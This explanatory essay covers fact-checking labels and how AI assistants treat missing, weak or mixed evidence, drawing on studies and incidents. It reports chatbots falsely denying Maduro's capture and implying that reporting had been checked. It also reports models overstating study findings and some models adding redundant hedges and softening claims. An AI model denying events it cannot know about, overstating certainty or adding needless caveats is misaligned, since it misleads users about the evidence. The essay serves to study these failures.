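In 2023 almost all the US agencies judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus, and they agreed that China had not developed it as a weapon. In its 2026 statement, ODNI blames "gain-of-function" research, experiments that give a virus new abilities, which brings engineering back into the official account. ODNI still describes the leak as unintentional. An accidental leak is therefore a serious but unproven possibility, and nobody should call it debunked. Engineering is also unproven and has less support, and there is no good reason to believe in a deliberate release.

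### Experiments on labels

In late 2016, Facebook began marking some false stories as "Disputed" by fact-checkers. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) compared this tag with a blunter one, "Rated false". Nearly 3,000 Americans, randomly assigned to see headlines with one of the tags or with none, rated how accurate the headlines were. Without a tag, 29% of people thought the false headlines were somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false".

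The label "Rated false" worked slightly better than "Disputed". "Disputed" literally means only that somebody disagrees, which is true of nearly everything in politics. Yet it seems to have persuaded most of the people whom "Rated false" would have persuaded, perhaps because they assumed that Facebook wouldn't mark a story unless something was wrong with it. All the tagged headlines were false, so the strongest wording was bound to look best, and the experiment can't show how much harm "Rated false" would do on a headline that turned out to be true.

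Labels may also affect stories that don't have them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the unmarked ones slightly more accurate. These readers were making a poor argument from ignorance, because fact-checkers check only a small share of what people post. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, presumably because it was then clearer that nobody had checked the unmarked ones. Clayton and colleagues found no such effect from either tag, though their sample was smaller and they could have missed a slight one.

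Later research suggests that warnings work even on sceptics. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

These experiments used verdicts from human fact-checkers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested verdicts from an AI model. Just over 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some saw a fact-check of each headline by a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could not search the web.

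The model called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did far worse on the 20 true headlines, calling only three of them true. It called four false and was unsure about 13. Four of its 22 "false" verdicts, or about one in five, were therefore wrong.

Overall, the AI fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. When an AI fact-check wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When an AI fact-check of a false headline was uncertain, belief in that headline rose by about nine points compared with no fact-check.

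People may have reasoned that a fact-checker would have caught the story if it were false, and so taken the model's doubt as evidence for the story. Or the doubt may have made an absurd headline seem worth considering, much as "not ruled out" can. The model was unsure about only two false headlines, so the size of this effect could depend heavily on those two. Current models can search the web and would be unsure about far fewer headlines. But there will always be some claims that a model can't settle, and the result suggests that readers may find such claims more believable when the model says it is unsure.

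The wording of the doubt may matter. Park and colleagues (2021), in *The Presence of Unexpected Biases in Online Fact-Checking*, found that readers treated the verdict "lack of evidence" much as they treated "false". That wording seems to have lowered belief, while "I'm not sure" seems to have raised it, perhaps because "I'm not sure" is about the checker and "lack of evidence" sounds like a fault in the claim. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different claims and different kinds of checker. Giving both wordings to readers of the same headlines would be an easy way to test it.

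AI models can do much better when they explain the evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each told GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model responded to the evidence they found convincing. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But a conversation is very different from a short verdict, and the model mostly argued against theories that plenty of evidence contradicts, so the experiment doesn't tell us how to talk about claims that are still open.

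### For and against verdict labels

Critics on the American right have long accused PolitiFact of bias. An article in the conservative magazine Human Events alleged that PolitiFact's reporters dismissed what a speaker had said, "made up a different claim and checked that instead". The magazine has an interest in discrediting PolitiFact, but fact-checkers do have to decide which claim they are rating, and readers can easily apply the rating to a different one. Someone who saw "Pants on Fire" next to a claim that the virus was created in a laboratory could conclude that a leak had been ruled out, although Funke's article didn't say so. Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* tells readers that a rating applies only to the exact wording of the claim at the top of the page, and admits that one-word assessments can be "misleading".

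Fact-checkers may also be unable to rate claims as precisely as fine-grained scales require. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared ratings by PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they mostly agreed on outright truths and falsehoods, but much less on claims in between, such as those PolitiFact calls "Half True" or "Mostly False".

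Defenders of ratings can reply that many people will read only the label. Snopes uses ratings to help readers judge a claim quickly, and an American Press Institute interview, *8 good questions with PolitiFact's Angie Drobnic Holan*, presents the Truth-O-Meter as a way to reach new audiences. The experiments partly support this defense, since even two words under a headline reduced belief in false stories.

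Fact-checks without labels can still use vague words. FactCheckNI at first gave no ratings because it wanted readers to draw their own conclusions. When researchers asked it to sort its past articles into categories, it found that many of its written conclusions already used "accurate" and "inaccurate", and it had to work out what it meant by them. It then adopted seven defined labels. Its experience is a good reason to define such words even when they appear only in ordinary sentences, as they generally do in assistants' answers.

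Fact-checking labels seem worth having if they include "unproven". Without it, a fact-checker who can't settle a claim must either say nothing or overstate what they know.

### Supported, refuted or not enough information

Computer scientists who build automated fact-checkers usually include such a category from the start. In the standard scheme, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a claim, then decides whether they support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information to tell. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) made this scheme popular with *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other people then labelled each claim using only Wikipedia as evidence.

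The third label is harder to assign than it looks. Take the claim that Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes. Her Wikipedia article describes two and doesn't state that she never won a third, but an encyclopedia would almost certainly mention a third, so the right label is "refuted". If the claim is that she owned three umbrellas, their absence from the article isn't evidence either way, and the right label is "not enough information". The labeller has to judge whether the article is closed on the point, in Cummings's sense.

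The label also depends on how hard someone has looked. To check the quality of FEVER, the researchers had some people search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that bore on a sample of the claims. The ordinary labellers had found only about 72% of that evidence. Some claims were therefore probably labelled "not enough information" because the search was too short, although this doesn't mean that 28% of the labels were wrong, since one good sentence is often enough to settle a claim. The label is also always relative to the collection searched, because a claim that can't be settled from Wikipedia may be easy to settle from a newspaper archive.

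Training a system to use the third label, "not enough information", is also awkward. Researchers can show the system the sentence that supports or refutes a claim, but claims with the third label have no such sentence. The FEVER team therefore had to pair these claims with other text, chosen either at random or from a related page. A system trained this way may learn to use the label whenever the text is off the subject, and fail when the text is on the subject but leaves out something essential.

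*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova et al., 2022) tested whether models could detect missing evidence by deleting pieces of it. The models detected that the evidence was no longer sufficient 63% of the time when a date was missing, but only 21% of the time when the missing piece was an adverbial phrase, such as one describing how or where something happened. These models were small by today's standards, but language models that grade other models' answers can still treat a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't address it.

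Real claims often need a fourth category. *AVeriTeC*, by Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), collects 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers investigated. It adds a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, because a claim with good evidence on both sides differs from one with no evidence. Snopes rates some claims of both kinds "Unproven".

Professional fact-checkers also reject many claims that a three-way system could not. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) found that for most of the false claims it analysed, fact-checkers did not rely on direct evidence that the claim was wrong. They might instead show that it came from a satirical website or that its supposed source didn't support it. Such a finding can be a very good reason to disbelieve a claim, particularly if the person making it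 would have had no other way of knowing. But sometimes it shows only that the speaker had no grounds. Given Reid's accusation in August 2012 and the public record on Romney's taxes, a three-way system should have answered "not enough information". That would have been more accurate than "Pants on Fire" about what anyone outside Romney's circle knew.

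## What AI assistants do when they find no support for a claim

An AI assistant that checks a claim and finds nothing has to choose between "no" and "I don't know", as the people who labelled FEVER did. The right choice depends on where it looked. It can draw on what it learned in training, documents the user supplied and the web.

### What silence is worth in each place

Training data can't contain reports of events that happened after the knowledge cutoff. For claims about those events, s in the formula is therefore zero, and finding no support does not change the claim's probability. Finding no support is not much more informative for events in the last few months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years and the training data includes only the earliest reports.

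Events that take a long time to prepare are an exception. If a user says that Oslo hosted the Summer Olympics a year after the model's training cutoff, there is good reason to doubt it, because organisers choose host cities years ahead and the training data would contain many reports of the preparations.

Statements in the training data that there is no evidence for a claim can go out of date, just as old fact-checks do. If a good trial published after the training cutoff shows that a migraine drug works, an assistant that answers from memory will probably keep saying there is no evidence that it does.

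How much an assistant can conclude when a document doesn't mention something depends on what the document is meant to contain. If a tenant uploads a whole lease and asks whether it bans dogs, an assistant that finds no mention of animals can say that it doesn't. It can't say so if the tenant uploads only the first two pages, because a ban could appear later in the lease. Even the whole lease may not show whether dogs are allowed, because the building may have its own rules.

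Web search is the hardest to judge, because neither the user nor the assistant can see everything the search missed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, all drawn from BBC News stories published the same day. Stanford HAI's account of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, reports that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers put this down to the rules on copying and licensing web pages. Chatbots can often find the same news elsewhere, but if only the BBC has a story, some may find nothing.

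The language an assistant searches in also matters. One question was about a BBC Hindi report that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave the more common figure of 10–12%. An assistant that searches mainly in English could just as easily report no evidence for something that Hindi newspapers have covered in detail.

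When a rumour is new, the web may not yet contain a correction. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation from more than one of them both before and after it had published its own articles. A missing correction could explain only the earlier errors. Chatbots did better when NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*).

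### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of the technology magazine Wired, asked four AI services about it. Major news organisations had already reported the capture.

ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said the United States had not invaded Venezuela and suggested that "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" could cause confusion. Perplexity, a web search service, replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude first said it had no information about this, then searched the web. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that neither Claude nor Google's Gemini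 got the news wrong.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, similarly said that models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes the errors to how ChatGPT decides when to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

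Searching costs money and slows down the answer, so most assistants use an automatic system to decide which questions need a search. The companies don't publish how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that the company's system had flagged a question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

The Tow Center's test doesn't quite prove its explanation. Marcus found that ChatGPT was answering correctly a couple of hours after Wired's test, and suspected that OpenAI had patched that particular problem. A patch that quick must have changed what the system looked up or was told rather than what the model had learned in training, so the training cutoff was not the real obstacle in either case.

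ChatGPT didn't know about the capture because it didn't search, but that doesn't explain why it denied that the capture had happened. Its knowledge ended in September 2024, so it had no more grounds to deny the capture than to confirm it. Claude's first reply was the only honest one possible without a search.

ChatGPT also didn't treat the question itself as evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to US forces having captured Maduro since its training cutoff. If people are 1,000 times as likely to ask about a capture that has happened as about one that hasn't, the question alone raises the probability to about 50%. These numbers are invented, and people do ask about hoaxes, but a surprising question about recent events is a very good reason to search rather than lecture the user about misinformation.

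Perplexity's wording was arguably worse than ChatGPT's. "Not supported by credible reporting" implies that someone has checked the reporting, and a reader would naturally take that to mean that day's reporting. CJR is too generous in calling the answer "technically accurate" on the grounds that it mentioned Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That date applied only to his being president. The answer also said, without a date, that there had been no invasion, which was false.

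Later tests had mixed results. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, questioned four chatbots on 5 January, the same day as the Tow Center. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed Maduro's capture, while ChatGPT had access to the news reports but treated them as speculation. Searching doesn't help much if the model relies more on its training data than on the search results. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, describes how the blogger was still arguing with ChatGPT in April about whether Maduro had fallen. ChatGPT conceded only when he asked again in May.

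By then some chatbots were making a different mistake with breaking news. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* asked how Iran's air defences had performed against the air strikes of 28 February. ChatGPT accepted that the strikes had happened but added unconfirmed details about destroyed systems, while Claude separated confirmed facts from speculation. These are all single conversations, so they can't show how often any model makes either mistake.

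### The same facts with different coverage

The model in the Maduro case hadn't looked for evidence, but an assistant can also look properly and still misjudge what an empty result means. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) presents CROWN-QA, a test designed to measure this. In its main part, each question comes in two versions that have identical facts and differ only in how much the evidence covers.

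One question asks whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions of the question list the same three titles, including "Reliable Evaluation for Planning Agents", and none contains the phrase.

In one version, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, which should list every paper, so the right answer is "no". In the other, they come from the "highlights digest", which leaves most papers out, so the right answer is "unknown". The model has to infer from the list's name whether the list is complete.

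There are 2,500 such pairs, covering student records, grant rules, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. In half of them, the second version is incomplete, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete, but only for a narrower question, such as an index of the conference's main track when the user asked about all tracks. The table shows the error rates of three models with a plain prompt. Over-closure is the share of cases with the right answer "unknown" in which the model wrongly answered "no". Under-closure is the share of the remaining cases in which it wrongly answered "unknown".

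| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Tossing a coin for every answer would get both versions right a quarter of the time. Gemma did slightly worse because it answered "no" to nearly everything. All three models were more likely to say "no" when it wasn't justified than to fail to say it when it was justified.

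The models did worst when the text only implied that the evidence was incomplete, as with the highlights digest. Across the three models and the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" in 0% to 27.9% of these cases, compared with 82.4% to 100% correct "no" answers on the matching complete lists. The models mostly treated a digest, a news bulletin or a briefing summary as if it were a full register.

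These figures are uncertain for two reasons. The plain prompt, unlike a normal request to an assistant, asked the models to choose between the labels "certified negative" and "unknown" without explaining either, so some of the errors may come from the odd labels. The correct answers also come from the way Min and colleagues built the examples, not from human readers, so it would be useful to know how many people would overlook the word "digest".

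The two labels also don't allow for degrees of evidence. If a digest covered half the papers at a conference, not finding a paper in it would be modest evidence that the paper doesn't exist. A good assistant could say "probably not, but this is only a selection", but CROWN-QA has no way to give credit for that answer.

### Why better prompts moved the errors around

Min and colleagues tried several ways to improve the answers. They gave the models the rule to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact question. They then added an instruction to reason step by step, an instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt, or a second pass in which the model checked its first answer. Each cell below shows over-closure first and under-closure second.

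| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule and "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and second pass | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

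Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt halved its over-closure (answering "no" when it shouldn't) but more than doubled its under-closure (failing to answer "no" when it should). You would expect this from a model that can't distinguish the two situations, because an instruction to be cautious makes a model answer "no" less often, whether or not "no" is right.

The second pass made Qwen much more hesitant but made Gemma even more likely to say "no". A company that tested the instruction on one model and then used it with another could make its assistant worse.

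According to the paper, prompting "redistributes" errors and doesn't consistently remove them. That is a fair description of the second pass and of the cautious instruction's effect on Qwen, but it understates how much step-by-step reasoning helped. Adding reasoning to the rule raised the share of pairs that each model got entirely right, and Haiku's share rose from 67.1% to 79.8%.

The gains were very uneven, though. In the pairs with an incomplete version, reasoning helped a great deal when the text stated how complete the evidence was, either outright or in other words, and all three models got at least 94% of those pairs right. When the text only implied it, none got more than about 15% right. The models could apply the rule when the text stated what the evidence covered, but they couldn't infer it from the kind of source.

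Another experiment supports this. Min and colleagues asked the models to write down what the question covered, then what the evidence covered, and only then whether the evidence was complete for the question. When an answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (72% of wrong answers for Gemma and about half for the other two models). A typical mistake of this kind would be to describe the highlights digest as a full list of papers, which would logically lead the model to answer "no".

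A prompt can still make a model answer "unknown" far too often. With the second pass, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 57.7% of the implicitly incomplete lists, the best score of any model. But it recognised only 53.8% of the matching complete lists, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between the two kinds.

### Real conference papers and drug labels

Invented conferences allow a well-controlled experiment, but the wording can be artificial. Min and colleagues therefore built 533 more sets of questions from real conference proceedings and US drug labels. Each set has three versions: one contains everything the question covers, one is complete for only part of it, and one is a selection.

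For example, one question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for the drug atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". If the model is given the whole section and the phrase isn't there, the answer is "no". If it is given only the subsection on blood pressure, or the summary at the front of the label, the answer is "unknown".

Tests on real documents showed that a model's errors on one kind of text don't predict its errors on another. On the invented examples, Qwen wrongly answered "no" instead of "unknown" more often than the reverse. On real conference proceedings with the rule in the prompt, it answered "unknown" every time, even when it had the complete list of titles. Haiku, given the same rule and proceedings, correctly answered "no" for 99.2% of the complete lists but "unknown" for only 3.0% of the selections.

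Selections remained the hardest case. On the proceedings, no model did better with a selection of titles than with a complete list for a narrower question under any of five prompts. Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku recognised only 27.8% of the selections and Gemma 3.4%.

Drug labels were much easier. With the rule and reasoning, all three models recognised at least 85% of the label summaries as incomplete. The summary at the front of a US drug label states that it doesn't include all the information needed to use the drug safely, so the models didn't have to infer that it was incomplete. Anyone who publishes a partial list could help assistants and human readers by adding a similar sentence.

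These were small models. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B can run on a single graphics card, and Haiku was the smallest of Anthropic's models when it came out in 2025. Larger models are generally better at working out what a text implies, so they may well make this mistake less often. The percentages don't measure how the best assistants of late 2026 perform. Running the same pairs on those models would be easy, and the results for the implicitly incomplete lists would matter most.

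### Noticing what is missing

An assistant judging coverage sometimes has to notice that something isn't there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software.

A person could find the lines missing from a copy of a text by comparing it with the original line by line, and a simple computer program does it instantly. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few that aren't missing. The leading models scored around 95% on numbers, but no model scored above 40% on software changes.

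Models were much better at spotting added lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored nearly 99.5%. They suggest this is because language models work by attending to pieces of text, and a missing line leaves no text to attend to. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing improved scores by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look.

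The models in that study are now old, and the project's own site, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists the 2025 scores. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, an automatically collected table of results, includes a May 2026 entry in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an even older model, used code to do the comparison. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on software changes. If the entry is accurate, the right tool can solve much of the problem without a better model.

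An assistant that reads search results can't check them against a complete original, because it doesn't have one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a case closer to this. Many doctors now use AI to write up their consultations, and companies use a second model, known as a judge, to check the notes against the transcript. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes, then checked whether the judge scored the damaged note lower than the original.

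Across eight versions of the judge, the damaged note scored lower in 79% to 94% of cases when the damage was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would be right half the time. Rewording the prompt or asking the judge eight times didn't make it useful for finding omissions in a single note. The lead author's company runs judges of this kind, which could bias the results, but its own judge scored only 52% on omissions. The judges ran without step-by-step reasoning to keep costs down, so they might do better with it.

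Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one was in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. The most sensitive version of this method found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones. It still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the original judges could barely tell the two kinds of note apart.

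This weakness matters less when a user asks whether a lease mentions dogs, because the question already specifies what to look for. It matters more when someone asks whether there is any evidence that magnesium helps with sleep. The assistant might find ten pages, all from shops and health blogs, and fail to notice that none is a clinical trial or a systematic review. It could instead list the places likely to have good evidence, such as trial registers and the Cochrane Library, and check each one. Fox and colleagues tried their method only on clinical notes, so it may not work as well for web searches, but the assistant could at least tell the user which places it had checked.

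## How AI assistants hedge on weak and mixed evidence

Often an assistant does find some evidence, but it is thin or the studies disagree. Suppose three small trials have tested a herbal tea as a sleep aid. Two found a slight benefit and the third found none. If a user asks whether the tea works, a fair answer would be, "It may help a little, but only three small trials have tested it, and they disagree." An assistant can go wrong in several ways:

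- It can state weak evidence as settled: "Yes, this tea improves sleep."
- It can hedge what is settled. Asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, it might say, "Some studies suggest a possible link, but more research is needed."
- It can give one stock hedge whatever the evidence: "Research on this is mixed, so talk to your doctor."

The stock hedge is the hardest kind to notice because it is sometimes accurate. It describes the tea trials quite well, and a user would have to ask about several other claims to notice that the assistant gives the same answer every time.

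*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 about a third of US adults said they used AI for health information.

### Tests against systematic reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies that medical reviewers had used and checked whether the models reached the same conclusions. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the same outcome with another, and the model must choose "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

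"Insufficient data" means no study had enough data on the question to analyse. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed some data but could not draw a conclusion. "No difference" means they reported finding no difference. An assistant could say "there is no evidence that this treatment works better" in all three cases, so the test checks whether models can distinguish them.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models were most accurate when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. The better models often confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference".

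One question compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed to Covid-19 at school. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", relying on a non-significant result that covered only infections with symptoms. Altman and Bland criticized the practice of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference in 1995. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for writing medical reviews, lists it among the overclaims to scan for. Its example is "No difference in mortality was found", based on two trials with 200 patients.

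DeepSeek V3 also overstated a positive result. It concluded that the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, because fatigue fell significantly in the group that took the drug but not in the placebo group. That doesn't show that the two groups differed, and the reviewers' answer was "no difference".

The answer key has a similar weakness. Polzak and colleagues counted a review's "no significant difference" as "no difference". In a question about whether drains prevent cysts after surgery, one study had conflicting results and another found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong, although that may well have described the evidence better.

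Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism about poor studies. They report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, but only 41% when none did. But they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study supported, so the comparison partly measures whether the model agrees with itself. They also found that models did worse when the reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence as low, which is better support for their conclusion. Telling the models to grade each study first didn't remove this pattern, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

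All these models are now old. More recent ones can judge the strength of a study quite well when asked. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models and experts gave similar ratings to papers about microbes and cancer, though GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts and Gemini 2.5 slightly more lenient. But a model that can rate a study correctly may still describe it badly.

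### Summaries that claim more than the papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific papers and abstracts. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who a finding applied to, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary described the procedure as "a safe and effective treatment option".

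When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 summarised medical abstracts, the share of texts containing such broad claims rose by 26 to 73 percentage points. Claude models mostly stayed closer to the originals. When some of the models summarised full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high as in summaries by medical experts.

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. With an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's figure rose from 26 to 67 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether summaries were broader than the papers, not whether the summaries were wrong, and some of the changes they counted are harmless. For example, a summary that says coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, when the paper said it "did not", may be justified.

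Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as one possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the model rewrote the sentence to give it as the cause.

Depending on the model and task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. Belem and colleagues emphasise that most models raised it more often than they lowered it. That isn't true of all of them, as these figures for larger models rewriting findings as news show:

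| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. Users of different assistants may therefore need opposite warnings.

People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so no judge could be very reliable. The judging model still agreed with the average human view somewhat better than individual people did.

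### Hedging what is settled

Newer GPT models hedge more when someone asks them to check a text. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. The papers were all written before ChatGPT existed. The study then counted qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support.

In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 such qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.04 in the originals. Across all the paragraphs, it softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

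Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. They both classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60, most of them written by GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

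One paper measured how much summaries in the journal eLife simplified their subject, and its scores supported its conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, which was given only one paragraph without the scores, wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Both students judged this change unnecessary. A person given only that paragraph might have hedged too, but could also have asked whether the paper contained more evidence.

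The models added almost no qualifications when asked only to polish the text. They added many when asked to make it scientifically accurate, and the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. People who ask an assistant to fact-check a claim are making a similar request, so they may get the same unnecessary hedges. Nobody seems to have tested this with ordinary questions.

Models can also be too cautious when they give probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the results of up to 16 related experiments and asked for the probability of a biological claim, such as that a drug makes a certain gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. The models tended to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, but the probabilities were generally too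 low. Their calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often claims turn out true, was so poor that they scored about the same as answering 50% every time.

Igoe and colleagues chose the claims so that half were true. Most drugs don't noticeably affect most genes, so it was reasonable for a model to start with a low probability. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at separating true claims from false ones. The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to each new result. A model can therefore be too doubtful overall and still give too much weight to a single study.

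### Do hedges match a model's confidence?

An assistant may be unsure whether it remembers a trial correctly ("I think the trial found a benefit"), or it may remember it accurately but know that the trial was too small to be conclusive ("the trial was too small to be sure"). Most research on hedging concerns the first kind of uncertainty.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate how confident a model was in a statement, they asked it the same question repeatedly and checked how often its other answers contradicted the statement. They then calculated the average confidence in statements that used each hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

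Within a set of questions, the models' average confidence was similar whichever hedge they used, even though their confidence in individual answers varied widely. The confidence behind a given hedge also changed from one set of questions to another.

Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently, but this was largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different sets of questions was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 without the unhedged sentences. Such models therefore show a milder form of the stock hedge, in which a reader can learn something from whether the model hedges but much less from which hedge it uses.

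Repeated answers are an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear confident. Liu and Cohan also told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, an instruction ordinary users don't give.

Models may also fail to mention that their sources conflict. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of supporting text. Its average stated confidence was 92.5% with no text and 98.6% with a good explanation. When they added sentences that contradicted the explanation, GPT-4o's confidence was still 97.7%. That was reasonable enough, because it answered 90.5% of those questions correctly and probably identified which sentences to ignore. But a user who saw only the confidence figure would not have known that the sources conflicted.

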